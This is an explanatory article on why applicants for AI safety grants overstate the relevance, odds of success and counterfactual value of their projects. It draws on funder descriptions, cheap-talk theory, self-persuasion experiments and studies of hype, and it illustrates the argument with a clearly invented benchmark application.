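# Overclaiming and motivated reasoning in AI safety grant applications

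## What a grant application claims and what the applicant stands to gain

An AI safety grant is money from a philanthropist, a charity or a government for work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. An applicant tells the funder, outright or by implication, how much the work matters, how likely it is to succeed and how much it depends on the grant. Nobody can check these estimates when the funder decides, and the applicant gains if they are high. Overclaiming means stating any of these estimates more strongly than the evidence warrants, knowingly or not.

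Grants vary widely in size and purpose. A stipend pays one researcher's living costs for some months of research or retraining. A project budget pays for a single piece of work. In a 2023 call for applications, Oliver Habryka, who now runs a funding platform, cited two grants he thought particularly good: $23,544 to Daniel Filan for twelve more episodes of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and $316,000 to SERI MATS for an eight-week training programme. Seed money starts an organisation. Hazell (2026) recounts in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that SERI MATS began this way in 2019, when it was a side project of some students, with $250,000 from the funder now named Coefficient Giving.

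### Who gives the money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It gave over $400 million to the field in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that Coefficient funds. Coefficient also runs *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start new organisations.

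For a lone researcher with a small project, the larger change of the year is the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund, which took applications from anyone at any time. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, from August 2026, the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, explains that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable, and that the unusual grants he liked best caused legal trouble for the charity that houses the fund. The managers decided to put three-quarters of the remaining money, about $3.7 million in total, into existing applications and similar projects, and to give the last quarter to a successor. They also promised an answer to everyone whose application was pending.

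EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund reports that its usual grant is $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications all year. Its managers expect most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few great successes to make up for them. With such a funder, a modest chance of success hurts an application less than a modest potential benefit, so applicants have more reason to exaggerate how much good their project could do than how likely it is to succeed.

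Much of the old fund's remaining money goes through Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in the summer of 2026. Independent evaluators recommend grants there, and several funders share the cost. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hoped to run a new round every three months. Applicants who missed the August deadline should get an answer around 23 January 2027.

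The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also continues to make grants. It planned to give $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds, some of it for climate and animal welfare. Individual researchers can apply only with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive and administer the money. Smaller foundations invite proposals on particular themes. For example, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

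Governments also fund AI safety research. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from public and private partners, including OpenAI. Its first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, fewer than one for every thirteen applications.

Private funding has grown fast and could shrink again. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in the industry would also reduce safety funding. Grantmakers are also in short supply. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time, though he spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. Even if he is off by a factor of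 two, applicants are writing for very few readers, who have little time.

### What funders ask

Funders ask for fewer explicit estimates of impact than a newcomer might expect. Lightcone Commons requires applicants to fill in only four sections: what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. They can arrange the first three however they like. Applicants who estimate their impact therefore do so in free prose, and they choose how strong to make the claim.

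In the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, an older form that has since been replaced, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave applicants one to three sentences to describe "your organization's plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing". It also asked them to "try to be quantitative about your uncertainty" over whether the organisation would spend the money as planned, and gave sample answers in percentages. An applicant could truthfully answer 95% without indicating whether the work would succeed.

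Other questions on that form were about whether the project depended on the grant. The fund asked which other funders the applicant was approaching and how likely they were to agree, which funders had already refused and why, and how the plans would change with, say, half the money. It also required an anonymised list of the pay of all staff whom the grant might help fund.

Funders seldom turn the answers into a single figure. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and calculate only parts of a problem, such as the chance that a bill passes Congress. They judge how much the project would achieve if its team carried it out well and how well the team is likely to do so, and much of what they know comes from the applicant.

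### Three claims and their product

Behind the prose of most applications stand three claims that a reader could write down as numbers.

Existential-risk relevance is how much a project's success would change the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Hardly any project affects that chance directly, so the applicant has to supply a path to impact, the chain of steps from the project's output to the final benefit. For example, someone publishes a test, an AI company adopts it, and the company uses it to catch a dangerous model before release, but each step can fail.

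The probability of success is the chance that the project produces what the applicant promises. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would happen without it. If another funder would have paid for the project, or the researcher would have done the work in the evenings, some of the result would have happened anyway.

These claims multiply. Suppose that success would lower the risk by an amount *R*, and that success has probability *p* with the grant and *q* without it. The grant then buys an expected reduction of *R* × (*p* − *q*). Write *c* for (*p* − *q*)/*p*, the share of the chance of success that depends on the grant, and the same quantity becomes

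*R* × *p* × *c*.

The value of a grant is the project's importance multiplied by its chance of success and by how much the work depends on the funding. If any of these is zero, the grant is worth nothing. Funding an enormously important project that is sure to succeed achieves nothing if the researcher would have done exactly the same work unpaid. Exaggerations in the three terms also multiply.

This example compares two versions of an invented grant application with made-up figures. A researcher asks for $45,000 to spend six months building and publishing a benchmark of interpretability tools, which are software for working out what goes on inside an AI model. The benchmark is a common set of tests that lets people compare the tools and see which of them work. It has an impact only if outside teams use it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example values a benchmark that outside teams use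 at one unit in both versions, and treats outside use as the only measure of relevance.

| Claim | First draft | Honest revision | Draft divided by revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside teams use the benchmark | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The project succeeds | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Share that depends on the grant | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.8 | 0.1125 | 7.1 |

The product of the honest, revised figures is about a seventh of the draft's, although the researcher overstated no single claim by more than a factor of two. The draft implies that the funder pays $56,250 per unit of value ($45,000 divided by 0.8), while the revised figures imply $400,000. The project may still be worth funding at that price, depending on the funding bar, which is the value per dollar of the weakest project the funder is willing to pay for. Later sections derive the revised figures.

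A draft like this rarely states a probability of 1.0, but it can imply one. The researcher writes that safety teams "will use" the benchmark and doesn't mention other sources of money, so a reader who takes the text at its word accepts, without noticing, that teams are certain to use the benchmark and that no one else would fund it. The 80% is the only claim that looks like an estimate, and the researcher overstated it the least.

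### What the applicant gains

The most obvious gain is pay. In the example, much of the $45,000 would cover the researcher's living expenses for half a year. EA Funds observes in announcing its new fund that applicants who cannot get funding in time may have to settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. 80,000 Hours warns future grantmakers that they will have to turn down people who depend on them for their careers.

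A grant is also a credential. When a funder picks 60 projects out of 800, later employers can take the selection as a sign of the applicants' ability, however the projects turn out. In a field this small, the credential can also help people enter the field. According to 80,000 Hours, many of the people who staffed the new government AI safety institutes came from nonprofits and had first gained experience in grant-funded fellowships and research programmes. The training programme that began with $250,000 in 2019 now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. It admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so some alumni would no doubt have found such work without it.

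A grant can also help the applicant win the next one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's older form asked about significant recent funding, earlier grants from the fund itself, and past supporters who had stopped giving. A previous award helps the applicant answer the first two questions, while a refusal is something the applicant has to explain. But the fund tells past grantees that they must apply again, that earlier support does not guarantee more, and that different people will probably read the new application.

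A researcher who needs the salary may still be right that people will use the benchmark. But the researcher gets the pay and the credential whether or not anyone uses it, so if the 80% estimate should have been 45%, the loss falls mainly on the funder and on the applicants it would otherwise have funded.

### Lying, self-persuasion and mistake

Suppose the researcher writes 80% where the evidence supports 45%. The same figure can have quite different histories.

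The researcher may privately think 45% but write 80% because they expect an application with the honest number to be rejected. This is strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly stating something other than one's real estimate to win approval or money. Or the researcher may believe the 80% because of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, while sincerely believing it. They have thought at length about their own skills and only briefly about what could delay the work, and they stopped looking for problems once they liked the answer. The third possibility is honest error, in which the researcher's wishes play no part. They have never seen how such projects usually turn out and would have guessed just as badly about a stranger's project.

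One applicant can do more than one of these at once. If the researcher's private figure was 60%, then 20 of the 35 excess points are misrepresentation, and the other 15 are self-persuasion, ignorance or some of each. An evaluator who sees only one application cannot tell which. A pattern might show across many applications, because unmotivated errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, while motivated errors tend to favour the applicant. This test is imperfect because ignorance can also favour the applicant. For example, a newcomer who has heard of only one funder will sincerely overstate how much the project depends on that funder.

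Grantmakers differ in how they describe applicants. Habryka writes that applicants are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively", which often makes evaluation adversarial. 80,000 Hours writes that they "might stretch the truth" when life-changing sums are at stake. Hazell spent less effort guarding against deceit than he had expected. The vast majority of the people he dealt with seemed relatively honest and well-intentioned to him, though he adds that there are "grifters out there". All three sources report impressions rather than counts.

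These accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because Habryka is describing an incentive and Hazell is describing the character of the people he met. Applicants who have talked themselves into an estimate of 80% will come across as honest because they believe what they are saying. Hazell's experience is some evidence that outright lying is uncommon among the applicants he met, but it doesn't show how accurate their sincere estimates were.

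## Why applicants overclaim and whether it wins grants

An applicant loses nothing by writing 80% instead of 45%. Economists call such statements cheap talk because speakers can make them without losing or committing to anything, and nobody can verify them when the decision is made. How much a listener can learn from them depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

### What a funder can learn from an interested party

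In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can carry. In their model, a speaker who knows a fact sends a message about it to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects both. If their interests coincide, the speaker can report the fact exactly and be believed. If the speaker always wants a somewhat higher decision than the listener would make, exact reporting breaks down, because the speaker would have a reason to inflate any figure the listener would believe. The speaker can then credibly indicate only which of a few broad ranges the fact lies in, and the maximum number of ranges falls as their interests diverge.

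In a standard example from the model, put in terms of grants, project quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The funder wants to support each project in proportion to its quality, and every applicant wants the support due to a project 10 points better. Applicants can then convey at most two messages. Those below 30 call their project weak and those above 30 call it good, and the funder treats every weak project as a 15 and every good one as a 65. An applicant at exactly 30 wants to be treated as a 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If applicants want to look 25 points better than they are, the funder learns nothing from their messages.

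Many applicants want the money regardless of how good their project is, which is worse than a bias of 25 points. They will all say whatever will get them the most money, so a funder who understands this will ignore what they say and judge the project on what else is known about it.

In this model, the funder expects inflation and reads "excellent" as "average", so exaggeration gains applicants nothing on the whole. They still have to exaggerate, because a funder who is used to inflated figures will take a modest one as a sign of weakness.

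Real applications carry more information than this because the model's assumptions hold only partly. Evaluators can check a publication list or call a referee. Some applicants dislike lying and won't do it for $45,000. Applicants' and evaluators' interests also partly overlap, so a researcher who privately gives the benchmark a 5% chance may not want to spend half a year on it. The model fits best for claims that can never be checked, such as what the researcher would have done without the grant or how much one benchmark changed the chance of human extinction.

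### How applicants come to believe their own figures

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth and chooses what to say about it. Applicants may not know the truth, and wanting a grant can affect what they believe as well as what they write. In her classic 1990 account of motivated reasoning, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But what they want affects which memories they search for and which standards of evidence they apply, and they don't notice this because each step feels like ordinary reasoning.

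The benchmark researcher might ask why outside teams would use the tests and accurately remember two colleagues who wanted something like them, but never ask how many published benchmarks have only been run by the team that made them. On Kunda's account, the available evidence limits how far this reasoning can go. It is much easier to persuade oneself that a six-month project matters a great deal for the future of humanity than that it will take a week.

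The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people may have evolved to believe their own exaggerations because liars risk giving themselves away. Someone who has to persuade others therefore gains by believing the claim first. If Trivers was right, merely expecting to have to persuade someone should make people more confident.

A laboratory experiment in Munich tested this on 288 people. Each spent ten minutes on fifteen visual puzzles from an intelligence test, in anonymous competing groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing strangers, in brief face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were among the top two in their group. Their answer affected whether they won €3, and the payment rule made it best for them to report their real belief.

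Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of finishing in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. Boasting is an unlikely explanation, because the answers were confidential and dishonest ones lowered the chance of the prize. The difference loses statistical significance without a single very pessimistic participant, but a repetition with 400 new people produced a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. Half of all participants finish in the top two, so a well-calibrated group would have averaged 50%. In the original experiment, participants with nobody to persuade were therefore overconfident by nearly eight points, and the prospect of the interviews added about four.

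The experimenters also tested whether confidence helped candidates. Before the interviews, they gave each candidate a hint about the result. The hints were correct three times out of four, so some candidates became more confident than others purely by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of a candidate by about a third of a point, even though the interviewers earned money for judging accurately. About half of the effect came from the figure candidates stated aloud, and the rest came from their manner.

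Reviewers can't see an applicant's manner in a written application. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with written persuasion. Their participants also overestimated their own performance more when they expected to persuade someone. When they could choose what feedback to see, their choices brought them more good news, and the added confidence again made them more persuasive. However, the effect on beliefs was small. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) puts it at 0.11 standard deviations, about a third of the effect in Munich.

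Two of these three economists had run the Munich experiment. With their colleague, they then looked for self-persuasion outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where the organisers assign each team a side at random and allow fifteen minutes to prepare. Across four tournaments, 473 debaters from 58 countries answered questions just before they spoke. Some questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion on free movement within the European Union, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. The researchers again paid for accurate answers.

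Before the tournament, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, which opened a gap of 5.9 points between the sides. Both gaps were about the same size after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence. A third measure, in which debaters divided money between charities, showed hardly any effect before the debate.

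Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the shift to how debaters prepared. The debaters thought of more arguments for their own side but didn't account for having searched harder for them. The judges, who are experienced debaters, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly. Debaters evidently know that arguing a case has this effect, but it still affects them. An applicant who spends three weeks writing the case for a project and an hour on the section about risks is in much the same position.

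These experiments are good evidence that self-persuasion exists, but weaker evidence that it is large. The debaters' shift was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because journals prefer striking results or because experimenters picked topics that divide people. The 7.2-point gap is between two opposing sides, so each side moved only about half that far from neutral. The benchmark researcher's estimate, by contrast, is 35 points too high. A few months of wanting a project to succeed might well shift someone's beliefs more than fifteen minutes of preparing a speech, but these studies didn't measure that.

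Unlike debaters, applicants also choose their side. People tend to apply with projects they already think are promising, and those who think the same idea is hopeless don't apply. A funder would therefore see too much optimism even if the money didn't affect anyone's beliefs.

### What scientists admit to

Experiments of this kind don't show how often people knowingly exaggerate in real applications. *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) reports on an anonymous survey of researchers, which the main research funder in Dutch-speaking Belgium sent out and which received 704 usable responses. About 75% of respondents admitted that they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions in the past ten years, and 28% did so regularly. This was the most common practice on the list, which also included misusing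 leftover funds and putting too little effort into a review.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all applicants. The survey also measures only strategic misrepresentation and misses overclaiming that comes from motivated reasoning, because someone who sincerely believed an inflated prediction would have answered "never".

Conix and colleagues found no link between researchers' reported success in winning grants and how many of these practices they admitted to, though they had expected the most successful to admit to more. This is only weak evidence that exaggeration doesn't help applicants, because the study did not test it separately. Its single measure combined all the practices, including failings of reviewers that could not help anyone win a grant.

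Interviews give a better idea of what people are thinking when they exaggerate. In the 2010s, British and Australian research councils required applicants to describe the benefits their research would have outside universities. *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) summarises what academics said in interviews about writing these statements. One British professor said, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." Another complained of having to tell lies to do basic science. An Australian professor claimed that anyone too ethical to go along with this would be in trouble with their head of department.

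An Australian lecturer disagreed, arguing that fitting a project into a bigger picture took some imagination and was "not telling lies". That may be true of many such stories, but Kunda's account would also predict stories of this kind from people who have built a case they can accept.

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017) is a journal article based on interviews with 50 academics at two research-intensive universities, one in each country. Such a small, narrow sample cannot show how common exaggeration is, and readers remember a colourful quotation longer than a dull denial. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals went too far, and he trusted the expert reviewers to recognise fictitious claims. However, he was defending his own institution, and the reviewers may have missed some exaggerations.

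In The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, Chubb and Watermeyer's most useful finding for AI safety is that academics felt the most pressure to exaggerate when the benefit of their work was not obvious, as in theoretical physics or literary theory. The British councils had told applicants that scientific excellence came first and that they could explain why a project had no path to impact. Interviewees who had reviewed proposals disagreed about whether impact statements affected decisions at all. Many applicants still felt obliged to inflate them. Someone who wants to test interpretability tools has a similar problem when a funder asks how the work affects human survival, because the honest answer depends on several uncertain steps.

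### Whether promotional language wins grants

Applicants who exaggerate evidently think that it helps. The largest body of evidence on whether they are right comes from counting words.

In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) collected the abstracts of 901,717 research projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They compared the vocabulary of the first and last years and listed 139 adjectives that applicants often use to promote their work, such as "novel", "critical" and "groundbreaking". The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

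In total, the frequency of the listed words a little more than doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024) gives the increase as over 1,300%, but in Millar and colleagues' results that number is the average of the growth rates of individual adjectives. A few words that hardly anyone used in 1985 raise that average. For example, "sustainable" occurred once that year, and its frequency then grew by more than 25,000%.

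All of these applications succeeded, so the trend cannot show whether promotional words helped. Rejected applicants may have adopted them just as fast. The NIH also tells its reviewers to score proposals for "significance" and "innovation", so applicants who call their work significant and innovative may just be addressing those criteria.

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, could compare funded proposals with rejected ones. They had the full text of 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, which had funded 16.8% of them. They also had 3,210 proposals from a single university to two US agencies, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. They calculated the percentage of words in each proposal that were on Millar and colleagues' list. The median was about 1%.

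They then estimated how the chance of funding varied with that percentage, adjusting for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and earlier grants, and for features of the proposal such as its length, readability and cost. At the Danish foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most promotional. An increase of one percentage point, such as from one promotional word in a hundred to two, went with 46% higher odds of success. The American proposals showed a similar pattern, though very few were highly promotional.

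The study is a correlation, and its adjustments cannot capture everything that makes a proposal good, so it does not show that an applicant can double the chance of a grant by adding adjectives. A team with a strong idea may be more enthusiastic about it and also more likely to win. Some of Peng and colleagues' other results fit that explanation. Among the grants that the foundation funded, the more promotional proposals led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. More promotional proposals also scored higher on a measure of novelty based on how unusual a proposal's combination of references is.

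Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that promotional words help to communicate real merit. But novelty, as they define it, cannot explain the link with funding, because the more novel proposals were no more likely to win. If the words helped, they either conveyed some other merit or worked regardless of merit. To see how the words might work, the researchers replaced them with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique". A language model usually scored the edited texts as less positive, but this does not show how human reviewers would have reacted.

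Counting words is also a crude way to detect exaggeration, since a method called "novel" can actually be novel. In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) examined how applicants use the eleven adjectives on the list that express novelty. Guidelines they wrote with a colleague treated a word as hype if, for instance, it was extravagant or deleting it would change nothing. Three annotators judged 50 sentences for each adjective. Of the cases they could agree on, they classed "novel" as hype in only 36% and "innovative" in 82%. The figure was 100% for "groundbreaking" and "revolutionary", but the guidelines practically ensured this by listing both words as hyperbole.

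This also weakens the evidence from the long-term trend. "Novel" gained more uses between 1985 and 2020 than any other word on the list, and about two-thirds of its uses in recent abstracts were ordinary description. A word the annotators classed as hype may still be accurate, because they judged whether the word was needed, not whether the project deserved it.

The opposite error, missing a draft that overclaims, may matter more for funders. The benchmark researcher's first draft overclaims without using any word on the list, so a funder who only counted adjectives would judge it sober.

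The evidence therefore suggests that enthusiastic wording does not hurt applicants at these scientific funders and may help them. The word counts are little evidence of whether inflated estimates help. The Munich interviews are better evidence that unjustified confidence persuades people, because chance alone made some candidates more confident. But the interviewers had heard only one sentence from each candidate and had no track record to consult.

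### Testimony from AI safety

Nobody appears to have compared successful and rejected AI safety applications in this way, so the evidence in this field is mainly what applicants and grantmakers have written about their own experience.

The fullest account by an applicant is Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023). Van Nostrand had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round. All three asked how a project would affect the world or humanity's prospects. Her projects tended to be narrow, such as testing vegans in the effective altruism movement for nutritional deficiencies. She thought this was a good project, but next to the question about impact it felt "small and sad". She felt an urge to invent things and to "express far more certainty for far more impact than I believe".

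The pressure sometimes affected her plans as well as her wording. While applying for money to review the research on stimulants, she found herself adding a protocol that would let people test medication on themselves. She didn't want to develop it, and removed it before submitting the application. An applicant who was less self-aware, or who needed the money more, might have left it in and come to believe in it.

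She also reports that restraint worked in a recent application. She wrote only that the project would improve how people in effective altruism reason, without explaining why that would be good, and she got the money. She felt able to do this because she knew how the judges thought and because Lightspeed promised to ask if anything was unclear. Strangers to the field have neither advantage, and she suspects that their equally good projects lose out. She proposes several changes to the forms but admits that she doesn't know how typical her experience was.

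A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking only for himself, replied that he thought most applicants read the question as asking what consequences they expected from the project, not as a demand for a grand narrative. The answers he saw did not generally sound grandiose, and as far as he knew nobody had raised the complaint with the fund before. He thought it possible but unlikely that the question was putting many people off.

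He had read many applications and she was writing mostly about her own, so his view of the typical answer deserves more weight. But he would have had trouble seeing what she described, because people deterred by the question don't send an answer, and applicants have little reason to complain about a form to the people judging them. An inflated estimate also need not sound grandiose. "We expect several teams to adopt the benchmark" sounds like a plain prediction, whether or not the evidence supports it.

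Other readers of the post disagreed about how funders should respond. A former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a $2 billion philanthropy, agreed with Van Nostrand that such questions reward people who are good at bluffing. A researcher who had lived mostly on US government grants thought that dropping the questions would be worse. The researcher wrote that those grants required no explicit reasoning about impact, and that applicants competed instead on how well they knew the agency and its likely reviewers.

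A darker view of applicants has less evidence behind it. In 2022, when money connected with effective altruism was growing quickly, a pseudonymous post on the movement's online forum warned that "vultures" were coming. It claimed that people were boasting online about winning grants by pretending to care about a cause, but it identified no such grant. When readers asked for evidence, the poster cited hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and said the behaviour was not yet common. One reader objected that the main claim had no support, while another thought it plausible enough to be worth discussing.

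Later that year much of the money vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. In 2026, a forum user quoted the warning at length in *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* and worried that public talk of $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropic money would attract the wrong people. One commenter also worried about what the money would do to the movement's culture and expected a lower funding bar to draw in many new applicants, but called the word "vultures" insulting to people who were rationally looking for funding.

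The revival added no cases to the original. Easy money plausibly attracts pretenders, but these posts are not evidence of how many there are. Hazell's more favorable impression of applicants is at least based on investigating grants.

### What restrains exaggeration

Applicants have the least to lose from exaggerating when they will never deal with the funder again. An applicant who hopes for a second grant has a reputation to protect, and may gain more from being believed next time than from inflating a figure now.

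This restraint works slowly, because a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the benchmark researcher's 80% is accurate and that the true figure is 45%. If the project fails, the evaluator should now think it about 73% likely that the true figure was 45%, since failure had a 55% chance in that case and a 20% chance otherwise. If the project succeeds, the evaluator should think it 64% likely that the 80% figure was accurate. It therefore takes several grants to tell an applicant who exaggerates from one who is honest, and many people want only one grant, to support them through a change of career.

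Funders that make risky bets weaken the restraint further. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund expect most of their grants to achieve little, so a failed project there need not embarrass anyone. A project's outcome also mainly tests the applicant's estimate of success. It will never contradict a claim that the work depended entirely on the grant.

The small size of the field both discourages and encourages overclaiming. If a few dozen people investigate most AI safety grants and ask one another for advice, word of a misleading application can reach every major funder. But an applicant who knows those people also knows what they like to hear. And with so few funders to turn to, each refusal is more serious, which makes overclaiming more tempting.

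Evaluators can also punish hype directly. A commenter on Van Nostrand's post wrote that much of reviewing grants is having "a well-tuned bullshit detector", and thought this counteracts the incentive to exaggerate. Byrne made the same argument about his expert reviewers. If they are right, applicants do best with large but believable claims. There is no sign in Peng and colleagues' data that reviewers punished promotional wording at the levels applicants normally used, though applicants who feared a penalty may have used less of it.

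Such a detector works best on implausible-sounding claims. An evaluator will doubt that a benchmark could make advanced AI safe by itself. But neither 45% nor 80% would make an evaluator suspicious, because both are ordinary figures for a six-month software project.

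## Stating how a project bears on existential risk

In the first draft of the benchmark application, the researcher assumes that outside teams will use the tests. The researcher can reach a more honest estimate by writing the path to impact as a list of separate events instead of a story.

### Writing the path link by link

Each line of the list names one thing that has to happen between the project's output and the final benefit, precisely enough that someone could later check whether it happened. For example, "The benchmark shapes the field" is too vague, but "An outside research group reports results on the benchmark within a year of publication" is precise enough to check.

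The researcher then marks each link as *shown*, *argued* or *hoped*. A link is shown if it has already happened, in this project or in very similar ones. It is argued if there are good reasons to expect it but no direct proof, and hoped if the researcher can only say that it might happen. The researcher gives each argued link a rough probability, assuming every earlier link has held, and ends the claim before the first hoped link.

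The supporting details in this table are as invented as the rest of the example.

| Link | Mark | Support | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people can run the tests | Shown | A group at another university ran a pilot version | Not in doubt |
| An outside group uses the benchmark within a year of publication | Argued | Four of ten similar benchmarks; interest from the pilot group | 50% |
| Developers improve or abandon the tools that do badly | Hoped | None yet | None given |
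| An AI company catches a dangerous model with a better tool | Hoped | None yet | None given |

The 50% assumes publication. The chance of finishing the project is a separate claim, and including it here would count the same doubt twice. The researcher based the figure on ten published benchmarks from small teams, four of which outside groups had used within a year. With only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to two-thirds. The researcher may also have missed some benchmarks because nobody used them, which would make four in ten too high. The pilot group says it wants the full version, which suggests a higher chance of use, but saying so doesn't commit the group to using it. The researcher settles on 50%, though another careful person might have said 35% or 60%.

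The revised application could then read:

> If I publish the benchmark, I think there is a 50% chance that an outside research group will report results on it within a year. Outside groups did this for four of the ten similar benchmarks I looked up, and one group has already run a pilot version of this one. I hope common tests will show which interpretability tools fail, but I can't estimate how much that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

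If the funder wants more, a comparison is usually easier to defend than a number. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Van Nostrand says she has no idea how to state a project's effect on human survival per dollar, but often finds it easy to say that it is twice as good as something the funder has already supported. Zach Stein-Perlman gives funders similar advice in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). His own team quantifies what it can, but he thinks most people are right not to, because their rough calculations are often much worse than their intuition. He suggests that they collect some projects of similar value and compare new ones with those. The benchmark researcher might name a benchmark the funder paid for, note that it had a larger team, and say they expect fewer users than it had. Applicants can inflate comparisons too, but the evaluator knows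 the other project and can dispute the claim.

A reader of Van Nostrand's post added that applicants can often estimate limits on the size of a benefit they cannot measure. If only twelve groups released an interpretability tool last year, the benchmark will not soon transform hundreds of laboratories.

An applicant can get a grant without tracing a project's effects all the way to existential risk. Van Nostrand knew of a successful application to the Long-Term Future Fund that named an intermediate goal and let the fund managers decide how much they valued it. She calls this mild evidence, since the applicant was fairly well connected. According to *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund, which funds work on AI risk, prefers a clear path to impact but accepts a vaguer case if the project looks good enough. The intermediate goal still has to be worth something by itself. Van Nostrand would not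 accept "increase awareness" or "grow the movement", because growth helps only if someone knows what the new people should do.

### New labels for old work

An applicant can also overstate relevance by describing work they had already planned in the language of the funder's current theme. This is tempting because changing the work itself takes a lot of effort.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change their research topic. He studied competitions in which the NIH set aside money for a narrow topic, comparing who applied with how much money was on offer and how close the topic was to scientists' earlier publications. In his summary of the work, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he reports that scientists would want roughly $4 million in expected funding to change their topic by 30%, more than the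 NIH awards through any of its common grants. Winners published work closer to the funder's topic than equally good applicants who lost, but the difference faded after four to five years.

Myers illustrates these distances in his appendix with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an easy next step, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a slightly longer one. Myers estimates that the virologist would want about four times the expected funding to take the longer step.

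These prices probably don't apply to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas someone testing interpretability tools may need only a laptop and some rented computing time. Myers's measure of similarity also compares the terms in documents, so a change of vocabulary could register as a change of topic.

Some researchers do change what they study. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at German and Australian universities and found that adapting to funders affected the content of their research, including its quality. In a later overview, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), she describes changing the content as only one response, alongside changing how they seek money and how they use it. In *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, biomedical scientists describe considerable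 pressure to adapt their research as money concentrates on specialties that interest private funders, though they differ a good deal on how much this has affected them.

The wording of a proposal is much easier to change than the research. Government Executive (2026) quotes a scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who now leaves the phrase "climate change" out of US government grant proposals wherever he can. He has seen proposals that are obviously about the effects of climate change get through without trouble as long as they avoid the phrase. An AI safety applicant is more likely to advertise a connection to existential risk than to hide one, but in both cases the description changes while the research stays the same.

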